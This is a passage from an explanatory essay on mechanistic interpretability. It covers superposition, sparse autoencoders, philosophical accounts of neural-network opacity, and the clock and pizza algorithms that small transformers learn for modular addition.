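| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| x₂ | −½ | 0.866 | −½, 1, −½ | 0, 1, 0 |
| x₃ | −½ | −0.866 | −½, −½, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| x₁ and x₂ | ½ | 0.866 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the other two sums are −½ because their directions overlap with the active one. ReLU removes this interference, so the network passes on any single feature without error. When two features are active, it outputs both at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel out and leave the same activations as no features at all, so no later layer could distinguish the two cases.

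The node u responds to all three features. Its activation is 1 for x₁ and −½ for both x₂ and x₃, so telling x₂ from x₃ also requires v. If x₁ were "the text is in French", x₂ "mentions a dog" and x₃ "contains a date", nobody would identify these three properties by looking at u alone. Each property corresponds to a direction in the plane rather than a single node.

This arrangement works well if the features are rarely active. Suppose each one is active in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others. Then 99 percent of the inputs with at least one active feature have exactly one, and the network handles those perfectly. If each feature were active half the time, that share would be only about 43 percent.

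### What training does when nodes are scarce

Others had suggested superposition, but Elhage and colleagues wanted to demonstrate it beyond doubt. They invented the data so that they would know what the features were. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compressed the features into fewer nodes and reconstructed them by the method above, using the same directions for storing and reading and a ReLU at the end. Training set the directions and a bias for each output. The loss was the squared error, with more weight on features the researchers had declared more important.

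How the network stored five features in two nodes depended on how often the features were zero. When they were never zero, it stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four features in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A larger network, with 20 features and five nodes, also stored more features as zeros became more common. Without the ReLU at the end, it always kept only the five most important features.

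The loss formula shows why ReLU matters. Without ReLU, any overlap between two directions causes an error, whether positive or negative. With ReLU, a negative overlap causes no error as long as only one feature is active, as with the −½ above. A pentagon also has positive overlaps. When one feature is active, the five sums are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. A bias of −0.31 would remove the two unwanted positive values, but would also lower the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. Training has to balance the benefit of storing another feature against this interference.

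For two features, we can calculate when sharing a node is better than giving it to one of them. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The shared node stores x₁ − x₂, and two ReLU nodes read its positive and negative parts to recover x₁ and x₂. This fails only when both features are active and cancel out, which happens with probability p² and produces two errors of size 1, so the average squared error is 2p². A network that stores only x₁ and always reports 0 for x₂ has an average squared error of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below ½. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it.

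Elhage and colleagues conclude that a trained network may be imitating a much larger one with a separate node for each feature. A layer of n nodes has room for this in theory, because although it has only n directions at right angles to one another, the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. The researchers also warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" and suspect that the neat shapes are partly peculiar to their experiment.

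### How the account has changed

Later work has shown that nodes can become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them. Lecomte and colleagues found in 2024 that random starting weights can tie several features to the same node, and that some training methods then keep them there. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) still defines polysemanticity as a way of handling a limited number of nodes. It seems better to leave this explanation out of the definition, since it covers only some cases.

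Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the directions of features, not by what the nodes respond to. The directions must overlap, and a single procedure must be able to recover every feature with little error. The mixture of French and dogs isn't superposition, because its features lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, even though both nodes are polysemantic.

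Whether a feature can be recovered also depends on the method. When one node stores x₁ − x₂, a weighted sum can account for at most half of the variation in either feature, however rarely the features are active, but ReLU recovers rare features almost perfectly. Researchers often search for a feature with a linear probe, which is a single weighted sum trained on the activations, so a feature may be present even if the probe does badly.

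Computing new things with shared nodes is harder than storing things in them. Braun and colleagues reported in 2025 that a network with 50 nodes computed ReLU for 100 inputs better than it would have by handling 50 perfectly and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and others later found that the set-up had unintentionally mixed the inputs, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network did share its nodes without such mixing, but it needed a different loss.

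Researchers have found features that do not fit a single direction. One language model, for instance, represents its count of characters as positions along a curve. According to Barez and colleagues, superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much it contributes to polysemantic nodes compared with the other causes. The experiments with invented data prove that training can produce superposition, which makes it a reasonable guess, but they can't show how common it is.

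### How a sparse autoencoder works

If language models do store features as overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find these directions. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that they train on the activations of the first. They run the language model on a large collection of text and record the activations at one place in it, which gives a list h of numbers for every token. The autoencoder turns this list into a much longer one, typically four to eight times as long for the middle layers, and then tries to rebuild the original:

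z = ReLU(W₁h + b)

ĥ = W₂z

Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the squared difference between the original list and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on activity, which pushes most of the numbers in z to zero, so that only a few are left to describe each token. The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising the number of active entries would be more direct, but that number usually doesn't change when a weight changes slightly, so training would have no slope to follow. The columns of W₂ also have to keep a length of 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making the description any simpler, by halving all the entries of z and doubling the columns, as we did with h₂ in the XOR network.

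Each entry of z, together with its column of W₂, is one learned feature. The column gives the feature's direction among the activations, and the entry measures how strongly the feature is present at a given token. The features come without labels, so researchers collect passages where a feature is highly active and have a person or a language model infer what the passages have in common. They can test the resulting label by having a language model use it to predict where the feature will be active. They can also change the feature's strength inside the original model and see whether the output changes as expected from the label.

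The penalty can be lower for a description that differs from the one used to generate the data. In the example with three features in two nodes, x₁ and x₂ together give the point (½, 0.866). Describing this point with two learned features, one per direction, gives a penalty of 2λ. Because the point has a length of 1, a single learned feature for "x₁ and x₂ together" could reproduce it with a penalty of only λ. An autoencoder with six learned features, three for the single features and three for the pairs, can rebuild every such case exactly with one active entry. Its training loss is therefore lower than that of the original description, even though we built the example from three features.

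Something similar happens in language models. Barez and colleagues give the example of a learned feature for "starts with S" that does not activate on the word "short", because a separate feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. Researchers call this absorption. A person who relied on the label would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the first letter. In a larger autoencoder, one learned feature may split into several. A feature for "bank" might usefully split into one for investment banks and another for river banks, but it might also split into features that respond only to particular words.

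### Do the learned features belong to the model?

Sparse autoencoders have found millions of features in language models, and many of these have a clearer meaning than single nodes. Features can also explain what a model does using fewer parts. In a small language model, about 100 features accounted for most of its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, while about 1,500 nodes accounted for only half. But this test kept the part of the activations that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct, and removing that part severely disrupted the model.

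Board games allow a stricter test because the correct features are known. Karvonen and colleagues trained a transformer on records of chess games and checked whether the features that autoencoders found in it matched facts about the board, such as which piece stands on which square. The best autoencoders scored 0.48 out of 1 for matching individual facts and 0.85 for rebuilding the board. On a transformer with random weights, the scores were 0.11 and 0.01, so the autoencoders picked up something the model had learned. Linear probes, which were trained with the right answers, scored 0.98 on both tests, so the autoencoders also missed a good deal.

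For ordinary language models nobody has a list of correct features, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested these scores on autoencoders that had some weights fixed at random values, or directions kept close to their random starting points, with the rest trained as usual. On a test of how well a language model could predict from the labels where features would be active, these restricted versions scored 0.87 and fully trained ones 0.90. On a test that edited facts in the model, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. Good scores on these tests therefore don't prove that training has found the right directions. The method isn't worthless, though, since a random set of directions did markedly worse in another experiment, where researchers had to control a model's behaviour by changing a few features.

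The same researchers also made artificial data with 3,200 known directions in lists of 100 numbers. Two common types of autoencoder reproduced about 67 percent of the variation in the data but found only 3 of the directions, even counting any match within about 37 degrees. Another type found 99.9 percent of them. This is encouraging for that type, but on a real model nobody could check which type had found the right directions, and all of them might reproduce the activations well.

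An autoencoder trained to rebuild activations accurately can also use many features to represent something that has little effect on the output. In one model, an autoencoder used 593 learned features for a direction that had no effect on the output after the first token. A version trained to preserve the model's behaviour used two. Simpler methods often work better for practical tasks. Shi and colleagues report that ordinary classifiers detected concepts better than sparse autoencoders on average, including when there was little data or many labels were wrong.

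Training the same autoencoder again on the same data, but with different random starting weights, also changes the features. Often fewer than half come out the same, according to Barez and colleagues. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to return, while rare ones tend to change. Hu and colleagues write that such features "do not constitute a unique decomposition" of a model's activity. They also cite a finding that the spaces spanned by groups of features recur between runs even when the individual features do not. In the example of French and dogs, the features from every run would span the same plane, but they could be a and b in one run and a + b and a − b in another.

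Barez and colleagues advise researchers to treat the learned features as one workable description among several. Before relying on a feature, researchers should remove it to see whether the concept disappears from the model's answers, activate it alone to see whether the concept appears, and check that nothing else changes. Mathematicians have proved that the features are unique under certain conditions, mainly that the true directions barely overlap, but these conditions probably don't hold in large language models. Some researchers therefore retrain the language model together with its autoencoder and force the directions to be close to right angles. The retrained model can be broken down into features more reliably, but the same breakdown may not apply to the original model. Others split up the weights instead of the activations.

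## What is the difference between computing an output and interpreting a network?

When researchers label a feature and then remove it to see how the output changes, they are testing an explanation. A calculation of the output doesn't need this kind of test, because anyone can check it by repeating it.

Suppose we give someone the digit network's 13,002 parameters and a list of 784 numbers, without saying that the numbers are the pixels of an image. They can complete the forward pass in four and a half working days and, if they make no mistakes, find that the eighth output is the highest. They still won't know that the network classifies digits, that the image shows a 7, or what would have made it look like a 1.

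Computing an output means following rules to get one result from one input, which a person can do without understanding the network. Interpreting a network means describing how it gets its outputs over a range of inputs. The description must be shorter than the weights and use terms that people can reason with. Hu and colleagues similarly define mechanistic interpretability as a set of techniques for succinctly explaining a network's behaviour through its internal representations and computations.

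### Four tests for an interpretation

An interpretation covers many inputs, so we test it on new inputs from the range it is supposed to cover. We write down the outputs we expect before running the network because people easily find stories in complicated systems, as Lindsay (2022) warns in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*. Lindsay cites the philosopher Carl Craver, who wrote that misunderstanding often feels just as pleasant as understanding.

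An interpretation is also shorter than the weights. Its length includes everything a reader needs to use it, including lists of exceptions. "Multiply by the weights, add the biases and apply ReLU" is a short sentence, but a reader also needs the 13,002 parameters to use it.

An interpretation should let a reader work out what would change the output. To test this, we alter an input, a weight or a node, predict the result from the interpretation, and run the altered network. In the XOR network, one node counts the inputs that are 1, the other is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and the output is the first node minus twice the second. If we change the second node's outgoing weight from −2 to −1, the output for (1, 1) becomes 2 − 1 = 1, so the network computes "at least one" instead of "exactly one". A reader can predict this from the description of the nodes, but not from the table of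 four correct answers alone.

A good description of a network should let us predict which numbers will change when we remove a part and which will stay about the same, not only that the removal will do some damage. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches of how damage can mislead. Briefly switching off one brain region disrupts the birds' singing at once, but they recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change had also disturbed other regions, so it did not isolate what this one does. Language models can also partly compensate when researchers remove a piece of an attention step.

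Finally, people can reason with the terms of an interpretation. We can test this by giving the interpretation to someone who hasn't seen the network and asking them a question whose answer isn't written in it. They should be able to work out the answer, perhaps with a few lines of arithmetic. The statement "The output rises when nodes 7 and 12 are on and node 9 is off" may be true, but it doesn't help anyone who can't tell which images switch these nodes on.

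A written record of one forward pass fails all four tests. The weight file covers every input, and we can find the effect of any change by running the network again, but the file isn't a shorter description of the network, and few people can reason with it. The description "This network reads handwritten digits" is short and clear, but nobody could use it to predict the network's mistakes. Alex's account of the Jane Street puzzle as an MD5 program with a particular bug passes all four tests, even though it didn't help him work backwards to the right text.

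### What people mean by a transparent model

Lipton (2016) says in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that papers often call a model interpretable without defining the word. Lipton separates three properties that people might mean when they call a model transparent.

The first is simulatability, which Slack and colleagues tested with their online form. People disagree about how much time is reasonable for stepping through a model, but Lipton thinks that human limits keep this disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. By this standard, a small neural network can be more interpretable than a large linear model, despite the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A weighted sum over the pixels of a greyscale one-megapixel photograph requires a million multiplications, which at ten seconds each would take nearly four months without a break, while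 the XOR network takes one minute.

Decision trees can also become too large. A tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions in a row may have more than a million end points, although each prediction takes only 20 comparisons. Lipton therefore suggests distinguishing a model's size from the work needed for one prediction.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Even the weights of a linear model may lack one. Each weight seems to describe how strongly an input is associated with the output, but Lipton points out that the weight for a flu vaccination may be positive or negative depending on which other inputs the model uses.

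Suppose vaccination halves the risk of flu, from 20 to 10 percent for old people and from 4 to 2 percent for young people. There are as many old people as young people, and 80 percent of the old but only 20 percent of the young are vaccinated. The vaccinated group then has an average risk of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 percent, and the unvaccinated group 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2 percent. A model trained to predict flu without data on age would give vaccination a positive weight, and a reader might conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

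Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training reaches a single best solution, even on a new dataset. They have no such guarantee for deep networks. Lipton adds that humans have none of these three kinds of transparency.

The journal version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should define the term. It adds that a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs to perform as well as a deep network, and these inputs may be harder to explain than raw pixels or words.

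Simulatability alone is not enough for an interpretation, because a person can step through a calculation without noticing any pattern in it. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, also objects that tracing one input reveals little about a whole program. For example, a complicated program may immediately return an error message for some input, and anyone can follow that path. Tracing every path doesn't solve the problem, because there can be infinitely many inputs. To know that they had covered every path, a person would already need to understand the program's parts and how they work together.

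### Opacity after every step is known

Philosophers have debated a similar question about computer simulations, such as climate models, whose calculations nobody can check by hand. In 2009, Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for knowledge. He called it essentially opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible.

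By this definition, a network can be opaque to one person and not to another. The digit network is opaque to a student who has just downloaded it, but once the student has calculated its forward pass for one image by hand, that pass is arguably no longer opaque to them. Mistral Large 4 would stay opaque to everyone, because nobody could live long enough to calculate a single token by hand.

Beisbart (2021) objects in *Opacity thought through* that it is unclear which elements are relevant. The digit network has only three elements if we count each layer as one, and anyone can look up their results. Counting each multiplication instead gives 12,960 elements, but it is doubtful that anyone needs to know them all.

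Beisbart also imagines a super-scientist called Susan who has checked every step of a simulation. She knows that a variable v is larger than 1 at a certain step, and that one step earlier v was larger than 0.8 and two other variables were each larger than 0.1. She may still not realise that these earlier values are the reason v is now larger than 1. She also does not know what would have happened if one of the steps had gone wrong, unless she does a new calculation or knows the model well enough to anticipate the result.

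Susan lacks understanding, so Beisbart proposes a broader definition of opacity, in which a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. He draws on the philosopher Hills, who lists several abilities involved in understanding. Someone who has been told the explanation can easily do most of them, such as repeating it in their own words. The harder ones involve reasoning about similar but not identical cases. Many people who had filled in the online form correctly still failed at this when one input changed.

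Humphreys suggested that slowing a process down until a human could examine each step would make it transparent. Creel disagrees, partly because checking a long calculation could take more than a lifetime. Even someone who finished would not necessarily know how the steps work together or how much each contributes to the result.

### Which level of description is missing

The neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that we can almost never understand a complex system by extrapolating from its smallest parts. He described three levels at which people need to understand a machine that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as an example.

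The top level covers what the machine computes and why. The register adds, because addition fits what customers expect of a bill. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't matter, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and a refund cancels a purchase. Marr notes that these conditions are enough to define addition. The middle level covers how the machine represents numbers and which procedure it follows, such as writing them in ordinary digits and carrying when a column exceeds 9. The bottom level is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's wires and transistors. (The number of levels is not sacred. In a working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), Marr had listed four.)

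For the digit network, we know the top level because people chose the task, and the bottom level because they built the computer. The middle level must explain why this particular network reads digits. That explanation must involve the weights, and nobody has written down what they do. The forward pass is a complete procedure, but it can't provide the explanation because every ReLU network with the same layout follows it, including one with random, untrained weights. Lindsay thinks that most neuroscientists who study the brain are looking for something close to this middle level, a simplified set of steps that leaves out many details.

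Creel makes a similar distinction for computer programs. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider have considered using a neural network to decide which particle collisions to record, but they would lack this kind of transparency. They keep only about 100 of the 600 million collisions that occur each second, and some of them worry that nobody could say why the network had discarded the rest.

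Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Scientists on a dark energy survey knew what they wanted to calculate, but they found coding errors only when they compared the results of two popular software packages. Run transparency means knowing what happened when a program ran on a particular machine with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip stored bits in a telescope carried by a balloon, and reading the code would not reveal this. Users have a similar problem when a chatbot's answer changes with the load on the server.

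Creel argues that a person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. In a small trained network, we can trace how every node responds to a new image, so in one sense we know how the code works. But we don't know how the learned algorithm produces the answer, or how much each node contributes. Creel concludes that we lack functional transparency, even though we understand the separate algorithm that trained the network.

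Applied to the digit network, these accounts give different answers:

| Account | What people need | Do we have it, given the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton, simulatability | To step through a prediction in reasonable time | Doubtful, at 36 hours |
| Lipton, decomposability | An intuitive meaning for every part | For pixels, but usually not for hidden nodes |
| Lipton, algorithmic transparency | Guarantees about training | No |
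| Humphreys | To know all the relevant steps | Yes, for one image, after 36 hours |
| Beisbart | To know and understand why outcomes arise | No |
| Marr | The task, the procedure and the device | The task and the device |
| Creel, functional | To know the learned algorithm | No |
| Creel, structural | To know how the code carries it out | Partly, by tracing the nodes |
| Creel, run | To know what happened in a particular run | Only with a record of that run |

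Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about this network and still disagree about whether it is opaque.

### A fully known chip

Researchers can record all of a neural network's activations and change any weight, but neuroscientists have no such access to a brain. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether complete access leads to understanding. They applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Others had already photographed the chip and mapped its 3,510 transistors, so a simulation could reproduce the state of every transistor and wire. Jonas and Kording recorded about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second while the simulated chip started one of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*.

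Engineers understand this chip very well. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding two stored numbers), and then fetches the next one. The part that adds is made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. This description hardly mentions individual transistors, yet an engineer can use it to work out what the chip will do with a new program. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would lead to a similar description.

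They began by disabling the transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases all the games still started, and in 1,560 cases none did. Some of the remaining transistors were necessary for only one game. Transistors carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, and one game may need a function that another doesn't use while starting up, so a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs is not necessarily a "Donkey Kong transistor".

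Next they compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. Five transistors they show responded strongly to brightness, although none has a direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip found some real connections but missed others. Another method, which summarised the activity of all transistors in six patterns, picked out the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. These findings were correct but did not explain how the chip processes information.

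Jonas and Kording admit that brains differ from processors in many ways, and that they used the methods naively. Disabling transistors might have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. But their experiment shows that researchers can have complete data and full control of a system and still fail to find an interpretation, even when a short one exists. So if a similar search fails on a neural network, we can't conclude that there was nothing to find.

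Lindsay suggests instead testing the methods on artificial neural networks, which resemble brains more closely than a processor does. Nobody knows the correct answer for these networks, so researchers can't steer their analysis towards it. They would have to turn each finding into a prediction and check it with a new experiment on the network.

### Is the training recipe a better explanation?

Lillicrap and Kording point out that programmers need fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that can learn to recognise objects. The code doesn't contain what the network learns, so a complete description of the trained network consists of its elementary operations and millions of weights. Even with this description, they write, neither they nor anyone they know can say how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

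Lillicrap and Kording conclude that the best compact account we have of a trained network is its architecture, its loss and the rule for adjusting its weights. Students learn these in a course, and engineers can change them to solve new problems. The trained weights are of little use outside the original task. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists, too, ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

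The recipe is short, and people can reason with it, which helps them predict what will happen if they train a network differently. But they can't use it alone to predict what a trained network will do with a particular photograph, because the same code produces a cat detector from one collection of pictures and a car detector from another. The recipe explains how the network came about, but by the four tests it isn't an interpretation of the result.

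Lillicrap and Kording set a high standard for interpreting a network. They think a useful language for describing trained networks would let programmers write an image-recognition network directly, without training it. We can do this for XOR, where somebody deliberately chose all nine parameters.

Lindsay replies that there should at least be some description of how a network works that is shorter than a list of all its weights and activations. This seems plausible for trained networks, though not for random ones. It is also a modest claim, because a short description can still be hard to understand. The compressed image classifiers described earlier were much smaller than the originals, and people still couldn't make sense of them. The disagreement is about whether a description can be both short and usable. Lindsay doesn't promise that it can, and says that if a thorough search found nothing,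 neuroscientists should treat that as a result in its own right.

The microprocessor somewhat supports Lindsay's optimism, because the standard methods missed a short description that certainly exists. However, engineers designed the chip from such a description, while nobody designed the weights of a trained network.

### "It is just maths"

*Seeing without knowing*, an article about holding computer systems accountable, criticises the habit of equating seeing a system with knowing how it works. Some people do this when they argue that neural networks aren't opaque because they only do mathematics. Anand's remark that anyone who can understand a spreadsheet can understand AI is a friendly version of this argument.

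The claim is right that nothing in the forward pass is hidden. A computer can answer any question of the form "What would the network do if this pixel were darker?" This makes networks much easier to study than brains. It also makes "black box" a misleading name for a network with public weights, if the name suggests that nobody can look inside.

Someone who can check every step of a network's computation may still not understand what the steps achieve together. If checking the steps were enough, Jane Street's puzzle would be easy, since MD5 is just maths too. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif observes that people use "opacity" both for a property of AI systems and for what humans know about them. All of a network's arithmetic can be inspected, but a person who has read it all may be no better at explaining or predicting what the network does than before.

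### "Nobody can know how it works"

The opposite claim is that people can't know anything about how a neural network works. Lindsay reports a milder view, without naming who holds it, that networks are too distributed and unconstrained for us to expect a simpler description that humans could understand. Worden argues that engineers can use a theory of a large network only by running it, which comes close to the same view.

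Lillicrap and Kording, experts who have built neural networks, say they can't explain how one chooses a move in Go. Methods that made a network's nodes look meaningful have often proved unreliable. Some networks may also have no description that is both accurate and short enough for a person to use.

People do know some things about how neural networks behave. Engineers know the architecture and the training procedure, and anyone with the weights can calculate what happens when a node is removed. Katz and colleagues proved that some aircraft networks never give a certain wrong answer for inputs within a specified range. None of this amounts to an interpretation of the whole network.

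The fact that people don't yet understand a network also doesn't show that they can't. Lillicrap and Kording consider it possible that somebody will eventually understand a network trained on photographs, that only a superhuman intelligence could, or that nobody could. They suggest that researchers could look for a proof of impossibility. The complexity theorems described earlier don't provide one, because they concern only the worst case.

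## What does a successful interpretation look like?

For some small trained networks, researchers have found a procedure that is far shorter than the weights and that a person can use. The standard example is a network trained on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. On a clock, p is 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

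### A network that learned to add

Nanda, Chan and colleagues used p = 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their network receives two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers c. It is a small transformer that has one attention step, with four parallel parts called heads, and one layer of 512 ReLU nodes. Its layer sizes imply about 227,000 parameters. It receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 6 comes between 5 and 7.

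There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of them and tested it on the rest. They ran 40,000 passes through the training questions, shrinking all the weights slightly at each step, a technique called weight decay. After about 1,400 passes the network had memorised the training questions but still did badly on the others. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Memorised answers can't help with new questions, so the network must have learned something more general.

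### What the weights look like

The first weights in the network form a table with 128 numbers for each possible input. As with the residual stream described earlier, a single position among the 128 need not mean anything. But the inputs have a natural order, so we can pick one position and follow its value for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. A list of the kind found there might begin

2.00, −0.26, 0.89, −1.42, −0.46

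and few people would see a pattern in it. Yet it is the sum of two regular waves, one that rises and falls 14 times over the 113 inputs and one that does so 52 times.

Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and waves with the frequencies 1 to 56, each with a suitable height and shift. The Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave a list contains. It expresses the same weights in another form, without losing or adding information. In a table of random numbers, all 56 frequencies would be present in similar amounts. Nanda and colleagues found only six of noticeable size in the weights, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

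### Adding by turning

A wave of frequency k assigns each number n an angle, 2πkn/p, which is kn/p of a full turn. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. To add a and b, it has to add their angles, A and B. Full turns then drop out, just as multiples of p drop out of the remainder. Since the network has only cosines and sines to work with, it needs two formulas from school trigonometry:

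cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

Each candidate answer c has an angle C too. The network compares it with the sum of the other two:

cos(A + B − C) = cos(A + B) · cos C + sin(A + B) · sin C

The cosine and sine of C are the same for every question, so they can be weights of the last layer. The result is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network does this for several frequencies and adds up the results:

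score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

In the trained network each frequency also has its own coefficient, which we can leave out of an example.

Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. With k = 1, the number 5 has an angle of 257.1 degrees and 4 has an angle of 205.7 degrees. Together they make 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 after we subtract a full turn, and this is the angle of 2. The cosines and sines lead to the same place. They are −0.22 and −0.97 for the first angle and −0.90 and −0.43 for the second, so the cosine of the sum is 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees. The candidates score as follows:

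| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 more than the next-best candidate. The second frequency raises that gap to 1.60, because both waves peak at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. If we add k = 3, the right answer scores 3 and every other candidate scores exactly −0.5. Zhao notes that waves can reproduce the whole addition table this way for any p, though a network need not follow the formula literally.

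For p = 113, a single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, so a little noise could put it ahead of the correct answer. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so using both frequencies rules it out.

The formulas require multiplying sines and cosines together, which a layer of weighted sums can't do. Nanda and colleagues found that the attention step does part of this multiplication. It gives a and b weights that rise and fall in waves, and multiplies these weights by the stored values, which are also waves. Two of the four heads produce products such as cos A · cos B, and the other two make the stored waves stronger. The ReLU layer does the remaining multiplication.

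### Testing the account

Nanda and colleagues also checked whether the network depends on these waves. The map from the 512 nodes to the 113 scores contains 57,856 numbers. Ten directions among the nodes, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this map with an error of less than 0.55 percent of its size. Along these directions, cos(A + B) and sin(A + B) explained 93 to 98 percent of the variation in the activations.

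The researchers then altered the network and measured its loss, which here depends on the probability it assigns to the right answer. Spreading the probability evenly over all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| 433 nodes replaced by short formulas in waves of one frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Only the ten directions kept | 0.00000012 |
| Only the five frequencies kept in the scores | 0.00000007 |
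| The ten directions removed | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, whereas removing any other frequency did no harm. The network did worse than random guessing without the ten directions. It did better than before when the researchers kept only those directions, so what they had removed was mostly noise.

This improvement also means that the formula isn't an exact copy of the network. With one fitted coefficient per frequency, it explains 95 percent of the variation in the 1.4 million scores the network gives across all questions. The unexplained 5 percent hardly matters for the answers.

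Four more networks with the same layout but different random starting weights used the same procedure with other frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Removing these frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Because the frequencies differ, an engineer who knows the procedure still has to read them from each network's weights.

The account also helped to explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues tested copies of the network saved during training, both with only the five frequencies and without them. The procedure had formed gradually between rounds 1,400 and 9,400, while test results did not improve. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy jumped. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and others later described this as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. Varma's group used this description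 to predict, correctly, that a network can also lose its general solution, which they called ungrokking. Nanda and colleagues concede that their measures could not have predicted when the jump would come.

### How much work the algorithm saves

A person can predict this network's answers without knowing anything about waves. For 100 and 50, they add the numbers, subtract 113 and get 37. This prediction relies only on knowing the task, so it would work equally well for any network that adds correctly. To predict the scores of the wrong answers, or the effect of removing part of the network, a person needs either the weights or the algorithm.

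One forward pass requires about 277,000 multiplications. At ten seconds each, they would take 32 days without a break. The formula needs only five frequencies and five coefficients. A score depends only on the remainder when a + b − c is divided by 113, so someone with a table of cosines can list all 113 possible scores with 565 multiplications, in about an hour and a half. The same list works for all 12,769 questions, and finding a score in it takes one addition, one subtraction and a lookup.

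By the four tests described earlier, this is a successful interpretation. It holds for questions outside the training set, it is much shorter than the weights, it predicts the effect of removing a frequency, and anyone who can read a clock can reason with it. The conditions were unusually good, however. The researchers knew the task and could run every possible input, and they still report a great deal of manual work. (Ordinary addition inside a large language model is a harder case.)

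### The pizza algorithm

A small change to a network can easily lead it to learn a different procedure for modular addition. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers with p = 59. In a network with normal attention, they found the procedure above, which they called the clock algorithm. In a second network, they fixed the attention so that a and b always had equal weight. This network also placed the numbers on circles and learned to add, but its attention step could no longer multiply.

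It worked with the point halfway between a and b instead. Here are four pairs whose remainder is 2 for p = 7 and k = 1:

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51.4° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| 5 and 4 | 231.4° | 0.90 |
| 6 and 3 | 231.4° | 0.22 |

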